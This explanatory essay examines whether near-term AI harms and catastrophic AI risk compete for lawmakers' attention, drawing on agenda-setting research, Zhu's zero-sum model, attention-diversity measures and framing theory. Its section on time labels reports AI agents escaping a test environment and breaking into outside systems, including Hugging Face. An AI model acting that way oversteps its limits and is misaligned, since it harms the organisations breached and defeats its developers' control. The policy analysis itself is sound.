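# Near-term AI harms and catastrophic AI risk: how they compete for lawmakers' attention, and how agenda-setting shapes AI regulation

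## The two sets of concerns and what a policy agenda is

Lawmakers hear two sets of concerns about artificial intelligence (AI): near-term harms and catastrophic risk. Near-term harms are already occurring or close at hand, and include discrimination, fraud, deepfakes, job loss and injury to children. Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI contributes to mass death or comparable damage through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Legislatures can deal with only a few problems at a time. In 2023, an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful models, and a shorter statement put AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as an extinction risk. Since then, the people who raise these concerns have disagreed about whether the two sets compete for lawmakers' attention.

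One example of a near-term harm comes from Britain's visa system, where officials used an algorithm to help select applications and critics objected that it discriminated. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) count the pushback among the incidents that have driven shifts in AI policy. Another example is deepfakes, which are synthetic images, recordings or videos in which a real person seems to say or do something that never happened. The person may be a candidate before an election or a schoolgirl whose classmates have used an app to alter her photograph.

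Catastrophic risk is harder to illustrate with past events, because its worst cases have not happened. In one misuse scenario, a small group with little training gets the help it needs from an AI model to build a pathogen, then releases it. In a loss-of-control scenario, an AI system more capable than its developers pursues a goal they did not intend, and they can no longer correct it or switch it off.

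Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk that threatens human extinction or permanent collapse. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) uses the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, "a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". This covers a lasting dystopia as well as extinction, but probably not an engineered epidemic that killed fifty million people, though that would still be a catastrophe. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI (AI whose goals diverge from those of people) at one in ten over the coming century. His estimate is a considered personal judgement with no record of past cases to support it, and much of the dispute over AI risk is about whether such judgements should count in policy at all.

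### AI ethics and AI safety

A research community formed around each concern. AI ethics draws on critical theory, applied ethics, and science and technology studies, the field that examines how societies and technologies shape each other. Its researchers look for unfair treatment in systems already in use, ask who should be held responsible for it, and try to make automated decisions understandable to the people they affect. Many publish at the FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) conference, and their organisations include the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and the Distributed AI Research Institute.

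Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings on what a machine far more intelligent than people might do. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper, turned those worries into an engineering agenda of five problems, including how to keep a system from gaming its reward and how people can supervise work they cannot check step by step. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to wherever they do the most good, has heavily influenced the field. The Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI belong to the AI safety side.

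The two communities can diagnose the same failure differently. If a hiring model turns down qualified women, safety researchers tend to suspect that its objective was badly specified, so that it optimised something other than what the employer wanted. AI ethics researchers are more likely to say that the model has reproduced the employer's past hiring at scale, and to ask whether anyone should be using it. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, trace much of the friction to one factual disagreement about how likely AI agents are to escape human control. Safety researchers generally expect that it will eventually be possible to build agents capable of this, while AI ethics researchers consider the chance negligible in the foreseeable future. This disagreement leads to disputes about urgency, funding and good faith. Agreeing on the probabilities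 would not end the argument, because the two communities also differ in their values. Safety work tends to weigh the interests of the greatest number, including future generations, while ethics work gives priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens.

Roytburg and Miller examined how separate the two fields are in practice, using 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 2,874 were purely on safety, 2,959 were purely on ethics, and only 609 mixed the two. In the network of co-authors, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community, and 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between communities. But they sorted the papers by keyword, and another of their counts suggests less separation. Among researchers with at least two papers in the collection, 51% had used the vocabulary of both fields. So the fields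 are separated more by who works with whom than by what individual researchers know about.

### Why the time labels fit badly

People usually distinguish the two sets of concerns by time, calling one near-term and the other long-term. Stix and Maas see only "a fuzzy split" along that axis. They think researchers overstate the differences and warn that a perceived division can become a self-fulfilling prophecy. They attribute the split partly to disagreement about how much uncertainty a government should tolerate before it acts, and partly to a practical disagreement about whether a policy written today can still be useful once the technology has changed.

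Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, took the labels apart more systematically. They found four different things packed into them:

- capabilities: whether the concern is about today's systems or much more advanced ones;
- impacts: whether the effects come soon or far in the future;
- certainty: whether the problem is well understood or speculative;
- extremity: whether the researcher is interested in harms of every size or mainly in the largest.

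Each is a matter of degree, and a concern can sit at the "near" end of one and the "far" end of another. An unjust scoring system in use today may entrench inequality for generations, which makes it near-term in capability and long-term in impact. AI systems that help run critical infrastructure are also hard to classify, because they don't need superhuman intelligence but an accident could kill a great many people. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* uses them as an example of what gets overlooked when research clusters at the two ends. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that existing AI can also raise existential risk indirectly. Surveillance, disinformation and an arms race between states could each leave societies less able to prevent a nuclear war or respond to a pandemic, even if no advanced AI is involved.

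Some risks once labelled long-term have also become current problems. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) discussed highly effective AI-based cyberattacks, and the difficulty of containing a very capable system, as long-term questions. In July 2026 OpenAI's models were in the news because, as the German broadcaster DW reported, an agent (an AI system that takes actions on its own) had got out of a restricted test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a repository of AI technology. Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to three other organisations during tests, but they had not escaped, because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). AI safety researchers have adjusted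 their priorities to address these present risks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks for faster patching of vulnerabilities and shared reporting of serious AI-enabled cyber incidents.

Conversely, some fears classed as near-term harms are conjectures about the future, such as that synthetic propaganda will erode democracy or that a few companies will gain unaccountable power. Discrimination, another harm called near-term, will not end soon, and Bristow and colleagues point out that "near-term" can sound like an accusation of short-sightedness against those who work on it. "Long-term" can sound self-congratulatory. The labels "ethics" and "safety" are not much better, since concern for future generations is itself an ethical position and a biased police algorithm is a safety matter for the people it misidentifies.

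Dividing the risks by strength of evidence fits the actual dispute better than dividing them by when they might occur. Well-evidenced risks have documented victims and mechanisms, while speculative risks rest on argument and extrapolation. Sceptics of extinction scenarios usually object that nobody has shown the danger to be real, or that nobody could know, and seldom that it lies in the future. People who work on extinction risk have no special preference for distant problems, and many expect the danger within decades. They think a harm that large deserves effort even at modest odds. One weakness of dividing risks by evidence is that the boundary moves whenever a predicted event takes place, as the escape from OpenAI's test environment shows. The division also leaves out severity, the main concern of people focused on speculative risks. But unlike a division by time, it explains why the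 same person may take AI-assisted hacking seriously and dismiss machine takeover.

### The public agenda, the policy agenda and the decision agenda

A concern may be widely discussed and still have no place in a legislature's plans. Political scientists have made this distinction since at least 1971, when *The Politics of Agenda-Building* (Cobb and Elder, 1971) distinguished a "systemic" agenda from "institutional" ones. The systemic, or public, agenda is the broad range of controversies that a political community regards as deserving its attention. An institutional agenda, such as a legislative calendar or a court's docket, is the set of concrete items that a particular official body has scheduled for active and serious consideration.

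Later writers divided the officials' agenda further. John Kingdon, whose work most of the field still builds on, defined the policy agenda as the subjects to which people in government "are paying some serious attention at any given time". The decision agenda is a much shorter list within it, containing only the items on which officials are about to act, for instance by voting. Few subjects move from the first list to the second. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Agendas and Agenda Setting*, a textbook chapter, reports that about 3% of bills introduced in the US Congress become law, and cites the Green New Deal of 2019 as a proposal that was the subject of dozens of House hearings but never received a committee vote.

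Issues also move unevenly from the public agenda to the policy agenda. Cobb and Elder expected official agendas always to lag behind the public one, and to lag further in periods of upheaval, including technological change. They also proposed that a wider gap would bring more conflict. Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, reports a 2024 study by Schiff that compared social media discussion of AI with the attention of members of Congress. Public interest in AI led policymakers' interest, but only when people were discussing the technology's economic side. Discussion of its ethical implications had no such effect, even though policymakers were paying more attention to ethics. If that holds generally, the volume of public concern is a poor guide to what officials will take up.

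The break-ins by AI agents went through all three agendas in about five months. They were on the public agenda in July 2026, when they were in the news. By mid-October, officials in Brussels were working on them. Euronews broke the story in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) described an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic by the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. In early December the matter was close to a decision. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was assessing the two companies' replies and could open formal proceedings that month, which could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

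The passage was quicker in this case than it would be for most AI problems, for two reasons. First, the Commission was enforcing an existing EU law, the AI Act, whereas a legislature that starts from nothing has to draft a bill and find a majority for it. Second, the Commission could at least claim the authority to act, although lawyers contest how far the Act reaches, according to Constantin. Such doubts can take a problem off the agenda altogether. According to the Maricopa textbook, Congress considered regulating American professional football in 2016 after revelations about concussions, but the issue fell off the agenda because of questions about Congress's power over the league.

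### The distraction claim and its rival

Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, ask people to evaluate particular risks separately from the politics of risk. The dispute over distraction belongs to the politics. A person's view on whether AI might end humanity doesn't determine whether they think discussing that possibility in a hearing crowds out work on discrimination.

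The distraction claim is that talk of existential or catastrophic AI risk displaces attention to near-term harms. Displacement means that a rise in attention to one issue causes a fall in attention to another. Roytburg and Miller set out the argument without endorsing it. In their version, talent and funding may also run short, and the feared result is "deferred justice", in which people wait for fairness until someone has dealt with dangers that may never arrive.

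The opposing view is that attention to one AI risk draws attention to the others. *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* describes many links between the issues. Supporters of this view can cite those links and the policies that both communities support. On this view, a lawmaker who attends a hearing out of concern about human extinction might leave with questions about hiring software.

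## Why issues compete for a legislature's time

A lawmaker can worry about both hiring software and human extinction, but a committee can hold only so many hearings and a chamber can debate only one bill at a time. The tighter these limits are, the more the two sets of AI concerns compete, and the limits are much tighter at some stages of the legislative process than at others.

### Where the time runs out

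In the US Congress, a bill on AI usually starts in a member's office. House rules cap a representative's permanent staff at 18. Those people also answer letters, help constituents deal with federal agencies and run the district offices. The aide who covers technology usually covers several other subjects, and has less time for them while drafting an AI bill, which can take a few weeks.

The bill then goes to a committee, whose chair decides which subjects get a hearing and which bills get a vote. Representatives generally sit on no more than two of the House's standing committees. At a hearing, each member normally has five minutes to question the witnesses, so one round with 30 members lasts two and a half hours. The House Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles much of technology policy, is also responsible for health care, power supply and telecommunications.

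Floor time is even scarcer, because bills from every committee need it. The annual spending bills and the defence bill take up much of the calendar, and the Senate also has to confirm the president's nominees. Ending debate on a contested bill in the Senate takes 60 votes, after which opponents can use up to 30 more hours. Party leaders decide which bills are worth the time. If they spend a week on a bill that fails, other bills lose that week, and any bill that hasn't passed when the two-year Congress ends has to start again.

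Committees work in parallel, so one can take up deepfakes while another hears about AI-assisted bioweapons, and neither issue takes much time from the other. They compete seriously when both need floor time or the personal attention of the same few leaders.

### How public attention rises and fades

Public attention is limited, as lawmakers' time is. Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, tried to explain why the American public seldom stays interested in a domestic problem for long, even one that remains largely unsolved. His "issue-attention cycle" begins with a bad condition, often at its worst at this stage, that alarms only some experts and interest groups. Something dramatic, such as the urban riots of 1965 to 1967, then makes the public suddenly aware of the problem, alarmed by it and confident that someone can fix it soon. People gradually learn what a solution would require,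 including giving up arrangements that suit many of them. Cars, for instance, cause smog but also let millions of people get around. Some people become discouraged, others avoid the subject or get bored, and by then the public is usually discovering a newer issue. The old one passes into "a twilight realm of lesser attention", with occasional revivals.

When an issue loses the public's attention, it may leave behind programmes and offices that the government set up while interest was high. Downs's example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which was still running programmes after poverty had faded as a national issue. Peters and Hogwood (1985) looked for this pattern in the creation and replacement of US federal organisations, and found that activity peaked either during the period of greatest public concern or immediately after it. An issue that has lost the public's attention may therefore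 still be better off than one that never had it, provided its supporters secured a programme or office before interest fell.

Downs thought that only some problems go through the cycle. These problems tend to hurt a minority, usually under 15% of the population, result from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and lack lasting excitement. Algorithmic discrimination fits this description well because relatively few people know that a system has wrongly rejected them, employers and agencies save money by using it, and the evidence is mostly statistical. Extinction risk fits poorly because nobody has suffered from it yet, its potential victims include everyone, and it is exciting, unlike a biased scoring formula. Downs's theory therefore gives a reason to expect attention to algorithmic discrimination to fade, but no clear prediction about attention to extinction risk.

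The cycle also does not explain why one issue replaces another. Rogers, Dearing and Chang (1991) argued in *AIDS in the 1980s* that an issue moves through the stages, or gets stuck in one, because of how it fares in the competition for attention. They said researchers should therefore not treat issue cycles and competition between issues as rival explanations.

Hilgartner and Bosk (1988), in *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, described public attention as a scarce resource that problems compete for in "public arenas" such as the news media, courts and legislative committees. Each arena has a carrying capacity, which is the number of problems it can deal with at once. Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, reports that an American network newscast at the time had about 22 minutes for news, enough for 12 to 15 stories, and that the front page of *The New York Times*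 usually had seven or eight. When pollsters let people name as many important problems as they wished, they named no more than four or five on average.

Geels and Penna (2015) summarise Hilgartner and Bosk's ranking of problems, in which a handful reach "celebrity status", professionals and activists sustain a larger number, and most stay on the margins. Because the arenas are connected, a problem that gets into one can grow quickly in the others. A hearing gives reporters a story, for example, and the story may persuade another committee to hold a hearing. The problem stops growing when it reaches the limits on capacity, loses out to rivals or ceases to be dramatic.

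In Hilgartner and Bosk's account, problems compete with one another, and different definitions of the same problem compete for acceptance. The near-term and catastrophic concerns can be understood either way. If lawmakers treat them as separate problems, each competes with immigration and farm policy about as much as with the other. If lawmakers treat AI as one problem and give it one hearing or one bill, the two sets of concerns compete for the same slot, which makes the distraction claim much more plausible.

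### Long stability and sudden change

Baumgartner and Jones's *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) is about why policy on a subject can stay the same for decades and then change greatly in a few years. Most of the time, most subjects are handled by a "policy subsystem", made up of the interest groups, congressional committees and federal agencies that specialise in them. Their members come to share an understanding of the subject, its "policy image", and disregard whatever doesn't fit. In the 1950s the image of American nuclear power was one of progress. By the 1960s people had begun to associate it with environmental damage, danger to workers and the spread of nuclear weapons. The facts had changed somewhat, but opponents had also persuaded people to give more weight to considerations that specialists had known about all along.

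The change comes when people who are losing within a subsystem, or are shut out of it, appeal to the president, the parties, the wider Congress or the public, or take their case to another venue (another body with authority to act). If the new image of the issue spreads, the old arrangement can collapse quickly. Baumgartner and Jones called the overall pattern "punctuated equilibrium", a term from palaeontology. Several years without a law on a subject are therefore poor evidence that no law is coming.

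In *The Politics of Attention* (2005), Jones and Baumgartner traced the pattern to how institutions handle information. Agencies, lobbyists, think tanks and academics supply lawmakers with far more information than anyone can read, and the hard part is deciding what to ignore. Washington Monthly's *Low Information Lawmakers* (2015) quotes a later statement by Jones and Baumgartner: "The more information, the greater the problem of setting priorities or maintaining control."

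Jones and Baumgartner's central idea is disproportionate information processing, which means that the size of a government's response doesn't match the strength of the evidence behind it. Officials may overlook a problem until it is severe. They can also overreact to weak evidence, as in Jones and Baumgartner's example of the US attack on Iraq over supposed weapons of mass destruction. Part of the mismatch arises because issues crowd each other out. A warning that would lead to action when the agenda is fairly empty may lead to nothing when it is full. A proposal on deepfakes can fail because a budget fight or a war has used up Congress's time, even in a month when nobody there has mentioned extinction.

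Institutions add further delay by requiring large majorities and agreement between separate bodies. Small problems accumulate in the meantime, so when change comes it has to be large to catch up. Walgrave, Boydstun and colleagues (2017), in *The Nonlinear Effect of Information on Political Attention*, tested part of this by comparing US news coverage with congressional hearings. An additional news story affected hearings more during a "media storm", a sudden surge of coverage of one topic, than at other times. This is consistent with lawmakers ignoring most coverage until it passes some threshold.

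Even so, public attention is a weak predictor of law. Good Authority's *How policymakers ignore the public's priorities* describes a study based on 268 scholarly histories of US domestic policy since 1945. The study found minimal correlation between the public agenda and significant changes in policy through laws, executive orders, agency rules or court decisions. Major change on an issue was no more likely when Americans considered it the country's most important problem. The author argues that this is because public concern and media coverage usually don't alter how coalitions form inside government. The finding is hard to reconcile with Peters and Hogwood's result, though they counted changes to federal organisations, many of which would be too small to appear in a history of major policy. For AI, the study suggests that losing a few weeks of headlines may hurt an issue less than losing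 the time of the people who can negotiate a bill.

### Zhu's zero-sum model

The theories so far describe issues as competing but don't specify how much one gains when another loses. Zhu was more precise, describing public agenda-setting as a zero-sum process in which any issue that gains attention takes it from others. Earlier statistical studies had mostly followed one issue at a time. In a preliminary test on three issues, Zhu found that leaving out competing issues overstated the effect of news coverage on public concern by 30% to 78%.

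His model predicts the change in public concern about an issue from one period to the next:

$$\Delta P_t = b\sum_i M_{t-1}Q_{i,t-1} - c\sum_i N_{i,t-1}P_{t-1}$$

Here $P$ is the percentage of people who name the main issue as the country's most important problem, and $M$ is the number of news stories about it. $Q_i$ and $N_i$ are the corresponding figures for each competing issue $i$. The subscript $t-1$ marks figures from the previous period. The first sum represents recruitment, in which coverage of the main issue wins over people who were worried about something else. The second represents defection, in which coverage of other issues draws away people who were worried about the main one. The coefficients $b$ and $c$ measure the strength of the two effects and have to be estimated from data.

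As a hypothetical example, suppose 20% of people name issue A and 30% name issue B, with 12 stories on A, 4 on B, and both coefficients at 0.005. A gains 0.005 × 12 × 30 = 1.8 percentage points from B and loses 0.005 × 4 × 20 = 0.4 points to it, so A's net gain is 1.4 points and B's net loss is the same. With only two issues and equal coefficients, the total cannot change, so the zero-sum assumption is built into the arithmetic. Researchers can, however, use the data to test whether the estimated coefficients are positive, as the theory requires.

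Zhu tested the model on the federal budget deficit, the Persian Gulf conflict and the recession, the three problems Americans named most often between June 1990 and April 1991. He measured public concern with 16 national polls and counted 48 weeks of stories on the front page of *The New York Times* and the evening news of three networks. He had six relationships to estimate, since coverage of each issue could draw people from either of the other two.

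Only the deficit and the war clearly took attention from each other. Deficit news drew people away from worrying about the war (coefficient 0.53), and war news drew people away from worrying about the deficit (0.47). The war gained attention after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and again as the military build-up intensified, while the deficit gained attention around the government shutdown that October.

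News about the deficit or the war, however, increased concern about the recession, which is the opposite of what the model predicts. Zhu attributed this to reporters, who often speculated about damage to the economy when covering those stories. Recession news did appear to draw people away from the other two issues, but those estimates were not statistically significant. Zhu counted four of the six relationships as supporting the zero-sum rule, but two of the four are these insignificant estimates, so the firm evidence of mutual competition covers only one of the three pairs of issues.

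Zhu's evidence has other limits. He had only 16 polls for 48 weeks, so he interpolated most of the weekly opinion figures. The three issues made up only about 40% of poll answers, but he assumed that people moved only among them. He also acknowledged that totals for the whole population cannot prove that individuals switched from one worry to another. He measured only the public's concerns, and extended the rule to lawmakers by arguing that they are overloaded too and that a decision-making body has to rank the issues before it. He thought budgets were the best measure of that ranking.

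He allowed for exceptions to the rule, citing a study of news coverage of AIDS, cancer and sexually transmitted diseases in which the three issues were either independent or reinforced one another. All three are health issues, just as the deficit and the recession are both economic. This evidence is thin, but it suggests that zero-sum competition is least likely between closely related problems. The two sets of AI concerns are closely related, and supporters of the rival view to the distraction claim expect them to gain from coverage of another issue, as the recession did.

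### Share and count

A legislature can give more time to one subject even if its total time is fixed. Suppose it holds 10 hearings on AI in one year and 30 the next, and each hearing is about either near-term harms or catastrophic risk. If the near-term share falls from 80% to 50%, the number of hearings on near-term harms still rises from 8 to 15.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---:|---:|
| All AI hearings | 10 | 30 |
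| Near-term share | 80% | 50% |
| Near-term hearings | 8 | 15 |
| Catastrophic-risk hearings | 2 | 15 |

Near-term harms got almost twice as many hearings as before, but their share of the total fell, so whether they lost ground depends on the measure.

The general condition is easy to derive. Let $T$ be the total number of AI hearings and $s$ the near-term share, so that the number of near-term hearings is $sT$. That number rises from the first year to the second if $s_2T_2 > s_1T_1$. Dividing both sides by $T_1s_2$ gives

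$$\frac{T_2}{T_1} > \frac{s_1}{s_2}.$$

The number of near-term hearings rises when the total number of hearings grows by a larger factor than the near-term share shrinks. In the example, the total tripled while the share shrank by a factor of 1.6. With the same fall in share, a total of 16 hearings in the second year would have left the number of near-term hearings unchanged, and a total of 14 would have reduced it by one, to 7.

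If the legislature's committees were already fully booked, the extra 20 hearings on AI replaced 20 on other subjects. The zero-sum assumption can therefore hold for the legislature as a whole but not for AI. Whether near-term harms and catastrophic risk compete with each other depends on whether the number of AI hearings or the number of all hearings is closer to fixed.

A rising count of near-term hearings does not refute the distraction claim, which depends on how many there would have been without the surge of interest in catastrophic risk. The table does not show whether the surge reduced or increased the count. If public anger about deepfakes would have produced 20 near-term hearings in the second year anyway, the 15 that took place represent a loss of five. If lawmakers would otherwise have held eight again, the surge added seven.

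Counting hearings also treats them all as equal, though fifteen at which members perform for the cameras may do less for a concern than eight at which they learn something. Lewallen, Theriault and Jones (2021) examined the kind of information committees got from nearly 22,000 congressional hearings held from 1971 to 2010. They found that the supply of good information had declined rapidly in some issue areas and changed much less in others.

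The example also assumes that each hearing is about one concern or the other, but attention to AI often isn't divided that neatly. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, counted how often American messages about AI from 2017 to 2019 dealt with innovation, ethics or competition with other countries. Among 1,477 tweets by members of Congress, 28% dealt with ethics, 28% with innovation and 13% with competition. In 5,773 *New York Times* articles, the figures were 68%, 90% and 69%. The article figures add up to well over 100% because a long article can cover all three topics, while a tweet has much less room. A two-hour hearing, like a long article, has room for several concerns. Schiff's categories do not match the division between near-term and catastrophic concerns, and his data stop before 2023, but the overlap shows that a bigger share for one way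 of discussing AI need not mean a smaller share for another.

### How widely attention is spread

Researchers often want one number for how widely a legislature spreads its attention. Boydstun, Bevan and Thomas (2014), in *The Importance of Attention Diversity and How to Measure It*, compared the usual candidates using simulations and three real datasets. They preferred Shannon's entropy, a measure from information theory, to measures based on the Herfindahl index, which are less sensitive and can lead to spurious findings. If $p_i$ is the share of attention that goes to topic $i$, the entropy is

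$$H = -\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i.$$

It is zero when one topic gets everything and highest when all topics get equal shares. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit. In the first year of the example,

$$H = -(0.8\log_2 0.8 + 0.2\log_2 0.2) \approx 0.258 + 0.464 = 0.722.$$

In the second year attention to AI is more evenly spread. Both shares are 0.5, so $H$ is 1, the maximum for two topics.

Normalised entropy divides $H$ by the logarithm of the number of topics, so its maximum is always 1. With two topics that logarithm is 1, so the figures stay the same. Boydstun and colleagues advise choosing between the two versions based on whether changes in the number of possible topics are themselves meaningful.

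The choice of topics matters more than the choice of version. Suppose a researcher divides near-term harms into discrimination, deepfakes, fraud and child safety, and each was the subject of two of the first year's eight near-term hearings. Catastrophic risk also had two, so the five topics are equal and the entropy is 2.32 bits, the maximum for five. In the second year, suppose the 15 near-term hearings were split four, four, four and three, alongside 15 on catastrophic risk. The entropy falls to about 1.99 bits, or 0.86 when normalised. The same 40 hearings that seemed to show attention spreading out now show it becoming more concentrated, because one of the five topics took half of the second year's hearings.

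Entropy also does not show which topic has the larger share. A split of 80% to near-term harms and 20% to catastrophic risk has the same entropy as the reverse. It does not measure the amount of attention either, since 50 hearings on each concern would give the same entropy as one on each. Anyone using entropy to study displacement also needs the counts for each topic.

### Worry is not the same as attention

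Hilgartner and Bosk suggested that people have little "surplus compassion" for other problems after dealing with those that affect them personally. Psychologists have a similar hypothesis, the "finite pool of worry", that people have a limited capacity for worry, so when they become more worried about one threat they become less worried about others. If this were true of AI, fear of extinction might make people care less about discrimination, regardless of how much hearing time each issue received.

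The COVID-19 pandemic was an unusually good test because it brought a frightening new threat when many people were already worried about climate change. Evensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020. They found little evidence that concern about climate change had fallen, and respondents rated it a bigger threat than COVID-19. Following the same people avoids one weakness of Zhu's study, though two surveys can't rule out a temporary drop in concern between them, such as during the first weeks of lockdown.

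Sisco and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses*, measured worry and attention separately, using social media posts and surveys. As the pandemic spread, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not. People who became more worried about COVID-19 tended to become more worried about climate change too. The results support a finite pool of attention and count against a finite pool of worry.

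Both studies are about the public, and climate change had decades to become a settled concern, while most AI risks have not. If the distinction holds for AI, though, an opinion poll cannot show whether one issue has displaced another. Voters might be as worried about deepfakes as they were a year earlier, and tell pollsters so, while a committee replaces its planned hearing on deepfakes with one on rogue AI agents.

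## How the description of a risk points lawmakers to a remedy

Whether a committee holds a hearing on deepfakes or on rogue AI agents depends partly on how people have described each danger to its members. The description can also suggest a remedy. If an AI agent breaks into another company's computers, a witness can call it a cybercrime, which suggests more work for the FBI; a product defect, which suggests a lawsuit; or an early case of machines escaping human control, which suggests a rule that companies must test their models more carefully.

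### Frames and causal stories

Descriptions like these are frames. The communication scholar Robert Entman gave the usual definition in a 1993 article. Framing something means selecting some aspects of it and making them more noticeable, in a way that promotes a definition of the problem, an explanation of its cause, a moral judgement and a recommended remedy. These four need not all be explicit, since an audience that has accepted the cause and the blame can often infer the remedy.

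The response to the death of Molly Russell, a British girl who had seen harmful material on Instagram, shows how describing a problem differently can change the remedy. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on campaign strategy, early coverage dealt with children and social media, but attention moved to the design of the platform's recommendations after a coroner attributed her death partly to online content. People had seen the problem as one of personal discipline, which families should fix, but once they blamed the design, they looked to the company for a remedy. The UK's Online Safety Act later put legal duties on platforms.

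In a 1989 article, the political scientist Deborah Stone explained why so much of the argument is about causes. People put up with a bad condition if they think it is fate, and demand action if they think somebody brought it about. She called the competing explanations causal stories and sorted them into four kinds:

- accident: nobody directed the events or intended the result;
- mechanical cause: somebody intended the result and brought it about through a machine, or through people acting like one;
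- inadvertent cause: people acted deliberately but did not foresee the harm, or were careless about it;
- intentional cause: people acted deliberately and wanted the result.

Suppose a lender's software rejects a disproportionate number of Black applicants. The lender may call this an accident of the data, which needs a technical correction at most. A regulator may say that the lender caused it inadvertently, by training the software on past decisions without checking them, and the natural remedy is then a duty to test. If managers chose postcodes as a stand-in for race, the cause is intentional and the remedy is a penalty. If the software applies a policy that managers wrote to keep certain people out, the cause is mechanical, and correcting the software would leave the policy in place.

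Stone expected people who could be blamed to favour the story of an accident, and their opponents one of the other three. Who gets the authority to fix the problem also depends on which story wins. Engineers get it if the fault is described as statistical, and courts get it if the fault is described as a breach of civil rights. Crow and Jones make the related point that people competing over policy use stories to achieve their goals.

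Loss of control does not fit easily into this scheme. When a machine does something nobody wanted, it looks like an accident, which legislators cannot regulate. People who want a law therefore tend to describe loss of control as the inadvertent result of a company's choice to build a system it could not reliably control.

### Four descriptions of AI

The table traces four common descriptions of AI to the remedies they suggest and the committees of the US Congress likely to receive them.

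| Description | Cause | Victims | Who gets the blame | Remedy | Likely committees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination by automated decisions | Biased data, careless design | Rejected applicants, people wrongly arrested | Employers, lenders, police and their suppliers | Bias audits, appeals, damages | Judiciary; House Education and Workforce; for lending, House Financial Services and Senate Banking |
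| Danger to children | Chatbots built to hold attention | Children and their parents | Chatbot companies | Age limits, design rules, liability | House Energy and Commerce; Senate Commerce; Senate Judiciary |
| Loss of control | Systems that developers cannot reliably control | Potentially everyone | The most advanced developers | Testing before release, incident reports, means of shutdown | House Science; Senate Commerce |
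| A race with China | Slow progress at home, technology reaching a rival | The country as a whole | The Chinese government, sometimes US regulators | Export controls, research money, fewer rules | House Foreign Affairs; Senate Banking; Armed Services |

The committees are likely rather than certain because each chamber refers a bill by subject, and the sponsor can influence the referral by choosing the remedy. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, first introduced in 2019, would have made companies assess their automated decisions for bias and other harms. Its sponsors gave enforcement to the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, and the House therefore referred the bill to Energy and Commerce rather than to a committee that specialises in civil rights. Members of Energy and Commerce are used to thinking about consumers and companies, so they are likely to treat a complaint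 about equality as one about defective products.

Some venues can draw attention to a risk but lack the power to act on it. The House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, set up in 2023, can investigate and hold hearings but cannot send a bill to the floor. Even a description of AI that fits the committee's focus perfectly may produce headlines, but another committee would still have to take up the remedy.

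In the fourth description, unlike the others, too little AI is a danger. If the US is in a race, a rule that delays an American company's product helps the rival, whether it addresses biased hiring or the escape of an AI agent. The innovation frame, in which AI is a source of growth and better services, has a similar effect even without a rival. Both frames can justify some restrictions, such as limits on selling advanced chips abroad, but they make domestic regulation look harmful.

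### How ethics fared in federal documents

The innovation frame already dominated in Washington before the disputes of 2023. For *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) read 63 strategic AI documents that the federal government published between 2016 and 2020 and collected on its AI website. He coded every paragraph, more than 4,100 in all, for problems, solutions, events and frames.

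The innovation frame appeared in 59 documents, ethics in 57 and geopolitics in 37, and 36 documents used all three. But innovation was the most frequent frame in 40 documents, ethics in 12 and geopolitics in four.

The documents seldom referred to harm that had already happened. Nearly 96% of the events they mentioned were developments such as technical advances, business adoption and military rivalry, and the rest were scandals, disasters and protests. Wrongful arrests after faulty facial recognition and sexist hiring algorithms had been in the news, but the documents mentioned few such cases, and they rarely mentioned warnings from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. Officials gave little space to evidence of either near-term harms or catastrophic risk, so in these documents fears of catastrophe were not drawing attention away from near-term harms.

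The most common problem mentioned was that the country might fail to realise AI's benefits. Fairness and bias came up in 41 documents, usually as one entry in a long list. Together with inequality, rights, vulnerable groups and value alignment (getting AI systems to act on human values), they made up about 16% of mentions of problems. Cooperation (mostly between government and industry), research and adoption, access to data, and workforce training together made up 53% of mentions of solutions.

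Schiff found that officials often treated ethical concerns as a means to an economic end. In one document, for instance, the Commerce Department warned that suspicions of bias "may slow societal acceptance and adoption of the technology". This changes the remedy, because a person treated unfairly by a system might want compensation or the system's withdrawal, while an agency worried about slow adoption can be satisfied once people trust the system. Schiff also saw a more hopeful possibility, that turning "ethics" into routine checks for privacy and safety could bring an abstract concern into an agency's ordinary work.

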